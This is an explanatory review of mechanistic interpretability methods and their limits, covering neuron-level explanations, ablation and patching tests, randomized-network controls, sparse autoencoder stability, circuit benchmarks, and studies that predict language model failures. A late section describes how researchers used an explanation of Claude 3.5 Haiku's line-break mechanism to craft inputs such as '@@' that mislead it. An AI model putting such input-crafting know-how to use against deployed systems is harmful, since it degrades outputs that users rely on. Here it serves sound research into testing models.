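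Changing the activation of a single neuron in the "say a capital" group could switch the top answer from the capital to the state on most of 50 questions about state capitals. Gemma makes the same error without any intervention when it answers "Florida" for Tampa. If Gemma has a similar neuron that fails to respond on such questions, that would explain the error. Comparing the neuron's activation on questions Gemma gets right and wrong would test this.

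Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for polysemantic neurons. The evidence came largely from InceptionV1, an early image network whose last layer seemed full of neurons that responded to arbitrary mixtures of things. Cammarata retrained it with newer design features, keeping the size and data the same, and found that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. In smaller versions, one neuron might respond to many kinds of car, but the network did not start mixing cars with unrelated things.

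According to Cammarata, much of what looks like an arbitrary mixture comes from a neuron gradually extending its role. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata counts positive and negative activations separately and estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B, a language model from Alibaba, have one main role. About 7% have two related roles, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata calls the audits behind these estimates preliminary and warns that the percentages depend on how many weak activations one includes and what one considers a single role.

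The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), has firmer evidence. Ablating the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in another Qwen model raised its loss by only 2.9%. AI agents also wrote a short description of each neuron studied. Given a description, a second model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is a fairly easy test, since random text is usually about something else. Using the descriptions, the agents also wrote texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. Some neurons, however, remained truly polysemantic.

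The sparsity result came from one model, and some of its neurons were exempt from ablation. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss on 23 open models and measured how many neurons each had to keep. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed per token rose about twentyfold. Even if every neuron has one clear job, a complete explanation of one token may therefore be longer for a larger model.

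Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic on November 23, looked at what neurons add to the model's vectors as well as what activates them. They read these contributions with the J-lens, a technique for identifying the concepts a model represents in its intermediate layers (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, *Circuits Updates*). One neuron in Llama responds to two seemingly unrelated things, a password-cracking tool and the fourth Gospel, but it adds "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and John the author. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases sampled. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but most of these neurons represented concepts related to the fact.

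*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, however, found that in AlexNet, an early image network, explanations based on neurons were less complete and harder to understand than those based on the main directions in which the activations vary. This may not carry over to current language models, since Cammarata's results suggest that older designs are messier. In practical tests on open language models, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples, but better than a keyword search. Using neurons to steer the model's behavior worked about as well as using trained methods.

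Working with neurons avoids both training a transcoder and the errors in its estimates. It doesn't solve the problem of attention, because RelP also freezes attention. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### When a web agent invents a button

Most of these successes involve a short prompt and one word of output. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) applied the same kinds of tools to an agent that uses live websites. At each step, the agent received a list of the actions available on the page and had to choose one. It ran on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model by current standards, and 32.6% of its 2,071 actions were not on the list. For example, when asked to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on the site of the car dealer CarMax, it tried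 to type into a search box that was not on the list, although it could have clicked a link labeled "Shop". The agent seems to have chosen a strategy, searching, that the page did not offer.

The team first looked for the part of the network responsible for the invented actions. They amplified each neuron layer tenfold and added noise to separate parts of the attention layers, to see whether this would turn valid actions into invented ones. It sometimes did, but the results were strings such as "VAR-1000000000", not the plausible search boxes the agent invented by itself. They then adjusted several components together. The best combination corrected only 8.9% of the invented actions and spoiled 2.4% of the valid ones. The computation was apparently spread over too many components for this approach to isolate.

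The team could only partly trace the error to the input. Interventions showed that the list of actions influenced the agent's choice far more than the task description did, but not which property of the list led the agent to invent an action. In about half of the valid steps, the agent had used the same page element before and could copy it from its own history, so scrambling the list did not change its choice. The team also had no equivalent of exchanging Dallas for Oakland. When they removed the valid action that the agent had chosen, the agent invented one in only 38% of cases, and after one step the two runs had diverged too far to compare. Sparse autoencoder features didn't help either, because the ones that best separated invented from valid actions mostly promoted unrelated words.

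Prediction was more successful. Aghzal and colleagues trained a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of activations, to recognize when the agent was about to invent an action. The probe reached an AUC of 0.80 before the agent had written anything, meaning it would score a random invented action above a random valid one 80% of the time. A probe trained at the point where the agent starts to name the page element also provided a direction in which to shift the activations. This shift corrected 85% of the invented actions and spoiled 7% of the valid ones. If these rates held for all 2,071 actions, the share of invented actions would fall from 32.6% to about 10%. However, a corrected action is only guaranteed to exist on the page and may still be wrong for the task.

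The team could therefore predict many of these failures and prevent most of them without knowing what caused them. But the probe had partly learned the format of the prompt. When the researchers presented the same actions as a numbered list instead of in JSON, a common data format, the probe's predictions became much worse and the correction became much less effective. A developer who changed the format would have to retest the probe, and probably retrain it, before relying on it.

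## Testing whether an explanation is true

The explanation that a model answered "Austin" because it had worked out "Texas" is a claim about what produced the output. Successful predictions, like those the probe made for the web agent, are not enough to support such a claim. A careful tester would first change the part of the network that the explanation names, then apply the same method to an untrained network, repeat the work with new random seeds and data, and finally look for other explanations that fit equally well.

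### Removing and replacing components

The simplest intervention is ablation, which removes a component by replacing its activations with zeros or with their average over many prompts. The explanation that the "Texas" features produced "Austin" fails if ablating them leaves that word's score unchanged, or if ablating features that play no part in the explanation lowers it.

A component may never output zero in normal use, so ablation can put the network in a condition that never occurred in training. Patching partly avoids this problem by using an activation from another run. The tester runs the model on the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas", saves one component's activation, and inserts it while the model processes the Dallas prompt. If that component carries information about which state the city is in, the answer should change to "Sacramento".

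The second prompt, or foil, determines what the test explains. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that trace a model's computation, uses the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which should end in "Mary". If the second prompt contains a random name instead, the test shows why the model preferred "Mary" to that name rather than why it preferred "Mary" to "John".

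To test a whole circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and measure how much of the behavior remains:

faithfulness = [ m(circuit) − m(nothing) ] / [ m(model) − m(nothing) ]

Here m is the difference between the scores of two answers, and "nothing" is the model with every component ablated. If m is 5 in the full model, 1 with everything ablated and 4.2 with only the circuit left, the faithfulness is (4.2 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.8. Faithfulness can exceed 1, because a circuit may leave out components that push the model toward the wrong answer. Explaining a failure requires those components, so for that purpose a score of 1 is better than 1.3. Mueller and colleagues therefore use two measures, one that rewards high scores and one that rewards scores close to 1.

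The score also depends on how the tester ablates. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) cites a survey by Miller and colleagues, which found that seemingly insignificant choices had a large effect on faithfulness. When the paper then varied seven defensible choices in the analysis, the evidence no longer supported particular circuits.

### Swapping one step of a calculation

An interchange intervention tests a more specific claim, that certain activations stand for one step of a stated procedure. The tester writes the procedure as a small program, makes the same swap in the program and in the network, and compares the outputs. In an example from Mueller and colleagues, the program adds 17 and 25 by carrying a one from the units column. If certain activations hold that carry, copying them from a run on 30 + 47, where there is nothing to carry, should change the network's answer from 42 to 32.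 Over many such swaps,

interchange intervention accuracy = swaps after which network and program agree / all swaps

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, illustrate the measure with a tiny network that decides whether two inputs, each 0 or 1, are both 1. It computes two internal numbers and answers "yes" if they add up to more than 1:

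h₁ = 0.45 × first input + 0.05 × second input

h₂ = 0.05 × first input + 0.5 × second input

The four possible inputs give totals of 0, 0.5, 0.55 and 1.05, so the network is always right. The obvious explanation is that h₁ stands for the first input and h₂ for the second. To test it, the tester takes h₁ from one run (the source) and h₂ from another (the base). According to the explanation, the answer should be "yes" whenever the source's first input and the base's second input are both 1, which happens in four cases:

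| Source | Base | h₁ + h₂ | Program | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0.50 + 0.55 = 1.05 | Yes | Yes |
| 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 0.45 + 0.55 = 1.00 | Yes | No |
| 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 0.50 + 0.50 = 1.00 | Yes | No |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.45 + 0.50 = 0.95 | Yes | No |

In the other 12 combinations both answers are "no", so the answers differ in 3 of the 16 swaps. They differ in another 3 when h₂ is swapped instead, so the accuracy is 26/32, or 81.25%. Each internal number contains a little of the other input, and the network needs both of those small amounts to get past its threshold.

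Most of the 81% accuracy comes from swaps where almost any explanation would have predicted "no". Of the four swaps in the table, the only success had the same source and base, so nothing changed. An accuracy figure therefore means little unless it is compared with the score a wrong explanation would get. In this case the explanation was close to true. After one small training step, the network gave the same answers as before and agreed with the program on every swap.

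### Components that step in for one another

A true explanation can also fail an ablation test, because the rest of the network may compensate for the missing part. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied this in a Google DeepMind language model with 7 billion weights, using prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They measured how much each layer directly added to the score of the top answer, then ablated the layer and measured how far the score fell. For most prompts and layers, the score fell by less than the layer's direct contribution, although it should have fallen by at least that much, since ablation can also disrupt later layers.

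In their examples, a later attention layer contributed much more after they ablated an earlier one. Some neuron layers that normally lower the top answer's score also lowered it less. These changes only partly compensated for the ablation on average, but that can be enough to mislead a tester. Suppose a layer adds 3 points to the score of "baseball", and a backup adds 2.5 points only when that layer is missing. Ablating the layer lowers the score by only 0.5, so the layer looks unimportant, although it added 3 points in the run being explained.

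*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reduces the problem to two components, A and B, which both copy the input. The output is 1 if either of them is 1. Ablating either one alone doesn't change the output. Circuits with only A, with only B and with both all reproduce the output perfectly. They differ if we set A to 1 when the input is 0. The real output becomes 1, but the circuit with only B still gives 0.

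Testers can look for backup components by switching components on as well as off, or by ablating several together. But a network with 1,000 components has 499,500 pairs to test, and in a large model nobody knows beforehand which interventions will separate the pathways. Switching components on may also activate a pathway that was dormant in the original run, a problem Makelov and colleagues described in 2023. If that happens, the explanation passes the test even though it describes something the network could do rather than what it did.

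### A network that has learned nothing

The researchers who scanned a dead salmon knew that there was no response to find, so any response they found had to come from the analysis. A network with random weights can serve the same purpose, as it did for the saliency maps that outlined a bird without a trained model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this control into a statistical test. The tester applies the same method to a number B of randomized networks and calculates

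p = (1 + number of randomized networks that score at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1)

With 20 randomized networks the smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048, which is just enough to reach the usual 5% threshold.

The paper applied the test to linear probes on BERT, an early language model. Probes on every layer could tell positive from negative film reviews better than chance, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomized copies of the model. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only probes on the middle layers passed the test. A probe can work on a random network because the network still gives each word its own pattern of activations, so the probe can learn that "awful" goes with bad reviews. A probe's success therefore shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model computed it.

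Some findings pass the control. In Pythia-160M, a small open model, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The probes achieved much of this accuracy using only the names' initial vectors, before any layer had processed them. At the final layers, however, probes on the trained model did significantly better than probes on copies with the same initial vectors but random layers, so the layers had also learned something about geography.

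Sparse autoencoders have more trouble with the randomized-network control. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights and on randomized copies of those models. In many settings, particularly with the larger models, a language model's descriptions of the features predicted where they were active about as well for the randomized networks as for the trained ones. However, features in the later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range of words, while those in the randomized networks mostly responded to one word or a few. A good description score therefore doesn't show that a feature reflects anything the model learned, though comparing how abstract the features are might.

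In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomized part of the autoencoder but not the language model. In one version they fixed the features' directions at random values, and in another they let the directions move only slightly from random starting points. These partly randomized autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 on a test of editing specific facts, while fully trained ones scored 0.90 and 0.72. Researchers have treated high scores on such tests as evidence that an autoencoder has found the model's real features, and this comparison removes most of that support.

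*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* draws a broader conclusion, that researchers should treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. They would state which questions about the network it is meant to answer, what kinds of explanation they considered and how they measure error:

error of an explanation = average, over those questions, of the gap between its answer and the network's

Reports would also give a range of uncertainty and a comparison with randomized networks. A report might replace "the Texas features caused the answer" with the claim that these features account for 60% of the score difference between "Austin" and "Sacramento", with a range of 45% to 75% across rewordings and seeds, and never more than 5% in randomized networks. (These numbers are invented.) Researchers could still choose questions that favor their preferred explanation, but readers could see the choice.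 The paper exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to find hypotheses rather than test them.

### New seeds and new data

Training an autoencoder starts from random numbers, so researchers can train it again from different ones and see whether the same features appear. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) did this for Llama 3 8B with autoencoders of about 131,000 features. They paired each feature with its best counterpart in the other run. A pair counted as shared if the directions for detecting the feature and the directions for rebuilding the activations both had a similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means identical. Only 30% of the features were shared. For a smaller autoencoder on Pythia-160M, 42% were shared, and after nine training runs about 35% of the features in a typical run had appeared in no other run.

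Many of the unshared features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its closest counterpart in the second run responded to small groups of letters inside longer words, often in other languages. An older type of autoencoder gave more stable features, as did longer training, but larger autoencoders gave less stable ones. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder divides up the activations in a useful way, but does not give a list of the features the model truly uses.

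An explanation based on such features can still be true. Two autoencoders could divide "Texas" into different features and still support the same account of "Austin". Even if the second finds different features for Texas, replacing them with its features for California should again produce "Sacramento". Explanations based on neurons avoid part of the problem because neurons are part of the model and don't change between analyses, but the selection of neurons can still depend on the prompts and the cutoff.

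An explanation can also fail on new data. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a feature for refusing requests that researchers had found in chat conversations. The feature didn't carry over when the same model processed ordinary web text.

### Rival explanations

More than one explanation may pass all these tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, 2025) counted the explanations that passed in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A program could compute this as "either but not both", or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

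The team found 85 circuits inside this network that each computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each circuit's neurons could be read as logical steps in about 536 consistent ways, which gives more than 45,000 explanations in total. The team also started from two candidate programs and searched the network for places that matched them. They found 159 matches with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, including at least one for each program.

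As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate. These counts exaggerate the variety because they treat two circuits as different even if they share most of their neurons. The two matching programs, however, describe different calculations.

Results from networks this small may not hold for language models. Training on up to four tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, and a language model has to fit far more tasks into its neurons. But Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the final layers of a larger network that recognized handwritten zeros and ones. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger networks has to show why.

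It is also reasonable to accept several rival explanations, as long as they agree on the inputs that matter. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently and make the same predictions, and an engineer might likewise accept any explanation that predicts what a network will do. But *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that explanations which fit the observed data equally well can disagree without limit on new data, and *Explanation Multiplicity* found that its rival circuits were not interchangeable in what they computed. Anyone who wants to predict failures therefore has to look for a prompt or an intervention on which the rivals disagree.

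### The translated doctor

Lee and colleagues set three standards for an explanation. It should be falsifiable, meaning some experiment could prove it wrong. It should be reproducible, so that repeated analyses find the same mechanism, including on somewhat different inputs. And it should be predictive, so that it implies what the model will do in untested cases.

They illustrate these with a system that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" as "El doctor perdió un estetoscopio". The English sentence doesn't specify the doctor's gender, but Spanish requires one, and the system chose the masculine. Suppose researchers find a neuron that causes the masculine form, and suppose every doctor in the training data was a man and every man was a doctor. The neuron might represent "doctor", in which case the system assigns gender by profession. Or it might represent "male", in which case its role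 in choosing the masculine form is not a sign of bias.

Ablating the neuron would have the same effect whether it represents "doctor" or "male", and repeating the experiment on similar sentences would support both readings. Only a prediction about a kind of sentence missing from the training data can distinguish them. For example, on a sentence about a woman who is a doctor, the neuron should be active if it represents "doctor" and inactive if it represents "male".

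Lee and colleagues then rated four families of methods. Concept bottleneck models are networks that must first predict concepts chosen by experts, such as signs of arthritis in an X-ray, and then base their answers on those concepts.

| | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention weights | No | No | No |
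| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

None of the four meets all three standards. The ratings are the team's judgments of the literature, not results of a common test, and they don't cover attribution graphs. Attribution graphs can at least yield falsifiable claims, as the failed prediction from the graph for 36 + 59 showed.

### Benchmarks with known answers

Nobody knows the correct explanation of an ordinary network, so a proposed explanation can't be checked against it. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) therefore provides 86 small networks whose circuits are known. To build each one, the researchers assigned every step of a simple program to a component of the network. They then trained the network to match the program's output even when a component's activation and the corresponding step's value were both swapped for those from another input. Training also penalized the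 network if its output changed when they swapped the activation of a component outside the circuit. The benchmark showed a clear difference between two circuit-finding methods that had scored almost the same in an earlier comparison.

Researchers can also test autoencoders on artificial data whose features are known. Korznikov and colleagues combined 3,200 known features into artificial activations and trained four types of autoencoder on them. In the more realistic of two versions, all four reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them the most common ones. The fourth recovered 43%. If autoencoders trained on real models behave the same way, they will tend to miss the rare features that an unusual failure may depend on.

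*MIB* tests methods for finding circuits on four ordinary language models and on one network whose circuit is already known. One method, which patches every connection in turn and measures its exact effect, found some of the most faithful circuits on GPT-2. But on the network with the known circuit, it ranked a true connection above a false one only 28% of the time, worse than random scores, while the best approximate method reached 81%. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the exact method did badly because it was too slow to run on as many examples, and because it tests connections one at a time. These results come from different networks, so they don't prove that faithfulness scores favor the wrong circuits, but they are a reason not to assume that a faithful circuit is the true one.

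The benchmark also tests whether methods can locate a particular step. In the best layer of Llama 3.1, a method trained on the proposed procedure matched it on 84% of swaps for the position of the right answer in multiple-choice questions, but on only 65% for carrying the one in addition. Sparse autoencoder features did no better than plain neurons. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), a report on a competition that used the benchmark, describes substantial improvements from more flexible, nonlinear methods. These improvements are hard to interpret, because a flexible enough method can reach high accuracy even if the network does not follow the proposed procedure. Running the same methods on randomized networks would show how much of the improvement is real.

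A method that fails on a small network with a known circuit probably shouldn't be trusted on a larger model, but passing is much weaker evidence that the method will work on one. Each *InterpBench* network performs a single task, so it has too few features to show superposition. Its training also discourages backup components, because the output has to change whenever someone swaps a part of the circuit. Large language models perform many tasks and do have backups. The ordinary models in *MIB* have no known circuit, and their scores depend on the same interventions whose weaknesses the benchmark was supposed to avoid. *MIB*'s tests for locating a step also exclude every prompt that the model answered incorrectly, so even a perfect score on them would not show how the model goes wrong.

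## Using knowledge of mechanisms to predict failures

According to the philosopher of science Carl Hempel, a full explanation of an event could also have served as a prediction of it. In a 1948 paper with Paul Oppenheim, Hempel described an explanation as a set of general laws and particular facts from which the event follows. Anyone who knew those laws and facts beforehand could have predicted the event. By this standard, an explanation of a model's error is incomplete if no one could have used it to predict the error.

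Michael Scriven replied in 1959 with the example of paresis, a form of brain damage that occurs only in people with untreated syphilis. He argued that syphilis explains a patient's paresis, even though a doctor who knew of the infection would have predicted that the patient would not develop paresis, because most people with syphilis never do. Hempel answered that syphilis alone does not explain paresis, just as buying a ticket does not explain winning a lottery, although only people with tickets can win.

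Part of this dispute comes from leaving out the foil, the case used for comparison. Syphilis explains why a patient has paresis when someone without syphilis does not, but not why the patient has it when another person with syphilis does not. A doctor would need to know the second to predict which infected patients will develop paresis.

Scriven's kind of explanation is enough for some purposes. Curing syphilis prevents paresis even if nobody knows which patients would have developed it, and an engineer can likewise prevent a neural network's failure by removing something the failure depends on. But a hospital that wants to know which patients a model will get wrong needs Hempel's kind, a rule that separates those patients from the rest.

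### Checking whether the usual steps took place

*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested a rule for predicting whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model from Meta, will answer a question correctly. The rule is that a model that answers familiar questions correctly by following a certain procedure will probably answer an unfamiliar one correctly if it follows the same procedure, and incorrectly if it doesn't.

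Their main method, counterfactual simulation, has four steps. The question about state capitals is a simple illustration, though it was not one of their tasks.

1. Researchers identify a step that the model carries out on familiar questions, such as working out the state, and use interchange interventions to find the activations that hold its result.
2. They run the model on a new question, such as the one about Tampa, and save its answer and those activations.
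3. They insert the saved activations into runs on several familiar questions that the model got right, such as the one about Dallas.
4. They count how often these runs now give the model's own answer to the new question.

score = runs that give the same answer as the new question / all runs with inserted activations

If the model worked out Florida and answered "Tallahassee" for Tampa, then inserting its activations for Florida into the Dallas run should also produce "Tallahassee". The answers match, so the score is high. If the model instead answered "Florida", as Gemma did, the Dallas run still goes on from the state to its capital and produces "Tallahassee". The answers differ, so the score is low and the method predicts an error. The method doesn't require knowing the right answer to the new question. It also needs no examples of past errors, which is useful when errors are rare.

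Huang and colleagues measured success by the AUC-ROC, as Aghzal and colleagues did for the web agent. Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. For example, if the right answers score 0.9 and 0.6 and the wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the right answer scores higher in three of the four pairs. The AUC-ROC is then 0.75, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

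The five tasks were completing sentences like the one about Mary and John, judging whether a price lies between two limits, recalling facts, answering multiple-choice exam questions and following an instruction. For each task, the team made two shifted test sets by changing details that should not affect the answer, such as using a different currency format, adding spelling mistakes or putting the names into another language. They chose changes that noticeably lowered the model's accuracy. Rewording the sentences about names lowered it from 98% to 71%.

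Counterfactual simulation gave the best predictions on eight of the ten shifted sets, and its average AUC-ROC was 13.84% higher than that of earlier methods. The table shows its results on three tasks alongside those of the model's confidence (the probability the model assigned to its own output) and a linear probe on the last token of the prompt.

| Test set | Confidence | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
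|---|---|---|---|
| Prices, original | 0.793 | 0.955 | 0.907 |
| Prices, new currency format | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Names, original | 0.935 | 0.822 | 0.999 |
| Names, another language | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Exam questions, original | 0.810 | 0.804 | 0.785 |
| Exam questions, distracting text added | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |

The probe was the best of the three on the original price questions, but it did little better than guessing when the currency format changed. The web agent's probe had the same weakness when the format of the agent's action list changed. The performance of counterfactual simulation dropped much less.

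It had no clear advantage on the exam questions, where it did slightly worse than confidence on the original set and slightly better on the set with distracting text. Huang and colleagues attribute this to how little anyone knows about the mechanism. The questions range from international law to abstract algebra and share only their multiple-choice form, so the known procedure covers how the model selects an option but not how it works out which option is right. A hospital's questions would probably be more like these than like the price questions.

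False alarms can be common even when the AUC-ROC is good. With the new currency format, the model still answered 91% of the price questions correctly. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, then at an AUC-ROC of 0.856, a threshold that catches 80% of the errors would also flag about 25% of the right answers. Out of 1,000 questions, it would catch 72 of the 90 errors and raise about 230 false alarms.

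How well errors can be predicted also depends on which step is chosen. Activations that did better in interchange interventions generally predicted errors better. But some activations in early layers strongly affected the answer and still predicted errors poorly, probably because the model computes them easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. They resemble syphilis in Scriven's example, since the outcome depends on them but they don't distinguish cases with different outcomes.

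The basic assumption can also fail. Gemma handled cities around the world mostly without the usual order of steps, so a method that treated missing steps as a sign of error would probably have raised many false alarms.

### Networks that could have learned to count or to nest

Some predictions concern the general rule a model will follow on unfamiliar inputs instead of its answer to one question. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small networks with one to three layers to label strings of parentheses as true or false. The training examples fit two rules equally well:

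counting: the string has as many "(" as ")"

nesting: the string has as many "(" as ")", and at no point, reading from the left, have there been more ")" than "("

Every training string labeled true, such as "(())()", satisfied both rules, and every one labeled false broke both. The training data contained no strings that the rules would label differently, such as "())(", which has two of each symbol but closes a parenthesis before opening it. All 270 networks correctly labeled at least 99% of new strings like those in the training data, so an ordinary accuracy test could not show which rule each had learned.

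On 1,000 strings where the rules disagree, many networks clustered around either the counting rule or the nesting rule, but a smaller group accepted any string that began with "(". These networks can't have been relying on that rule for familiar strings, because it would have mislabeled half of the false ones. On unfamiliar inputs, a network can therefore follow a rule that had no visible effect on any familiar input.

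To predict which rule a network would follow, the team examined its attention only on familiar strings. Each layer had two or four attention heads, which compute attention in parallel. In some heads, the attention from the final token separated the positions where ")" outnumbered "(" so far from the other positions. In "())(", only the third position has more ")" than "(" so far. Networks with at least one such head were more likely to follow the nesting rule on the new strings. This was true among two-layer networks and also among three-layer networks. One-layer networks had no such heads and never learned to nest.

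To test whether the networks used these heads to check the nesting, Li and colleagues ablated the attention patterns by making every head spread its attention evenly over the string. Networks whose heads always attended to the violations (the positions with too many closing parentheses) became worse at rejecting badly nested strings, as expected. But most networks with such heads had another type, which attended to violations only if the string also ended in one. Ablation made these networks better at rejecting badly nested strings, so the attention pattern worked against the nesting rule even though it predicted it. Ablating one head at a time gave the same result.

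Ablation lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, and its effects on familiar and new strings were weakly correlated (0.24). Someone who tested these heads only on familiar strings would have concluded that they hardly mattered. Li and colleagues suggest that backup components make up for the loss on familiar inputs but become unreliable on new ones.

They found a similar predictor in 79 small language models that had learned to turn English statements into questions. From "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", a model should produce "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" It could do this by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front. The two rules give different results for a statement such as "My unicorn that does wait did move the dogs". Models with a head that attended to the main clause's auxiliary usually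 followed the main-clause rule on new sentences, but ablating these heads left the models' behavior essentially unchanged.

### Whether a prediction needs a true cause

A falling barometer predicts a storm without causing it. Philosophers have used this example against the other half of Hempel's thesis, that every adequate prediction could also serve as an explanation. Li and colleagues accept that their attention patterns may likewise predict a model's behavior without causing it. They argue that predicting behavior on unseen inputs is worthwhile in itself, whether or not the patterns are part of the mechanism. They compare their work to genetic studies that link red hair to tolerance of painkillers without showing that one causes the other.

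A pattern that doesn't cause an outcome can predict it only while something else links the two. A barometer, for example, stops predicting storms in a pressurized cabin. For the parentheses networks, the link was probably the training process. The team knew what the pattern meant because they had trained hundreds of networks on the same data and seen how each one treated the new strings. A company with one frontier model has no similar group of models to compare it with. Li and colleagues add that chance differences between training runs and the roles of single attention heads matter less in larger models.

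Huang and colleagues provide the best evidence for looking for causes. They found that predictors based on activations that helped produce the answer worked better when the questions changed than predictors based on other activations. Basing a prediction on a cause gives some reason to expect it to keep working under new conditions, although the parentheses networks show that a component's role can change between familiar and new inputs. A prediction can work without being based on a cause, but it is then harder to know when it will stop working.

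Knowing the cause of a failure is also more useful for preventing it than knowing a mere correlate, because changing the correlate does not remove the cause. An engineer who strengthened the misleading attention pattern to encourage nesting would probably have made the network worse.

### An input designed to mislead the model

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, used an explanation to design an input that would cause a failure. They studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break a line in text of fixed width, such as old emails and court rulings. A person can see when a line is nearly full, but the model receives only a list of tokens, without their character counts.

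In the main example, the lines are at most 50 characters long, and the last one stops after "also called", at 42 characters. The next word is "aluminum", which takes ten characters with its space and period. Adding it would bring the line to 52 characters, so the model should start a new line, and it gave the line break a probability of 0.79. When the next word in a similar prompt was "tin", which fits, the model continued the line.

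The team started from an attribution graph, then studied the attention heads involved. Several heads in the first layers combine the lengths of the tokens since the last line break into an estimate of the current position in the line. Other heads compare this with the width of the previous line to estimate how many characters remain. Later features combine that estimate with the length of the word the model is about to write. To test this account, the researchers replaced the activations for the current position with the average for other positions, and the model changed its decision about the line break to match the substituted position.

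The counting heads normally attend from one line break to the previous one. The researchers examined the same heads in other kinds of text and found that they sometimes attended to the characters "@@" instead. These characters mark off sections in records of changes to computer code, where it can make sense to start counting from somewhere other than the line break. This suggested that "@@" would disturb the count in ordinary prose. When the researchers inserted it into the aluminum prompt without changing the length of the line, the heads attended partly to "@@", and the model no longer predicted the line break properly.

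To test whether any unusual insertion would have the same effect, the researchers tried 180 pairs of characters in the same positions. Most had a moderate effect and left the line break as the most likely next token. A few substantially disrupted the prediction of a line break, and most of these were also associated with code, such as ">>" and "}}". Pairs that drew more of the heads' attention tended to disrupt the prediction more, as the explanation implies.

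This is a prediction in Hempel's sense, since the researchers derived a failure on a particular input before observing it. Lee and colleagues propose using a model's internals in a similar way before its release, to write test questions it is likely to get wrong. But the explanation didn't include a list of all the harmful pairs or an estimate of how often they would occur in real text. A tester could also have found "@@" without any explanation, because a standard keyboard can produce only about 9,000 pairs of characters, few enough to try them all. An explanation would be much more useful for failures that depend on a long and unusual combination of words, which nobody could find by trying every possibility.

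The task was also unusually favorable. Gurnee and colleagues chose it partly because the model does it well, which they think makes the mechanism clearer. Even so, their first attempt, which used probes and patching without features, made little progress because they didn't know which quantities to look for. They also didn't determine how the model works out the line width when earlier lines differ in length.

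### Which correct solutions will survive a change

The AIMO Interpretability Challenge (2026) tests predictions on harder tasks. AIMO stands for AI Mathematical Olympiad, a series of contests in which AI systems solve competition mathematics problems. In the proposal by Štefánik and colleagues, each entrant's program receives a problem, a model that solved it and a type of change to the problem. The program must predict whether the model will still solve the problem after such changes or will get most of the changed versions wrong.

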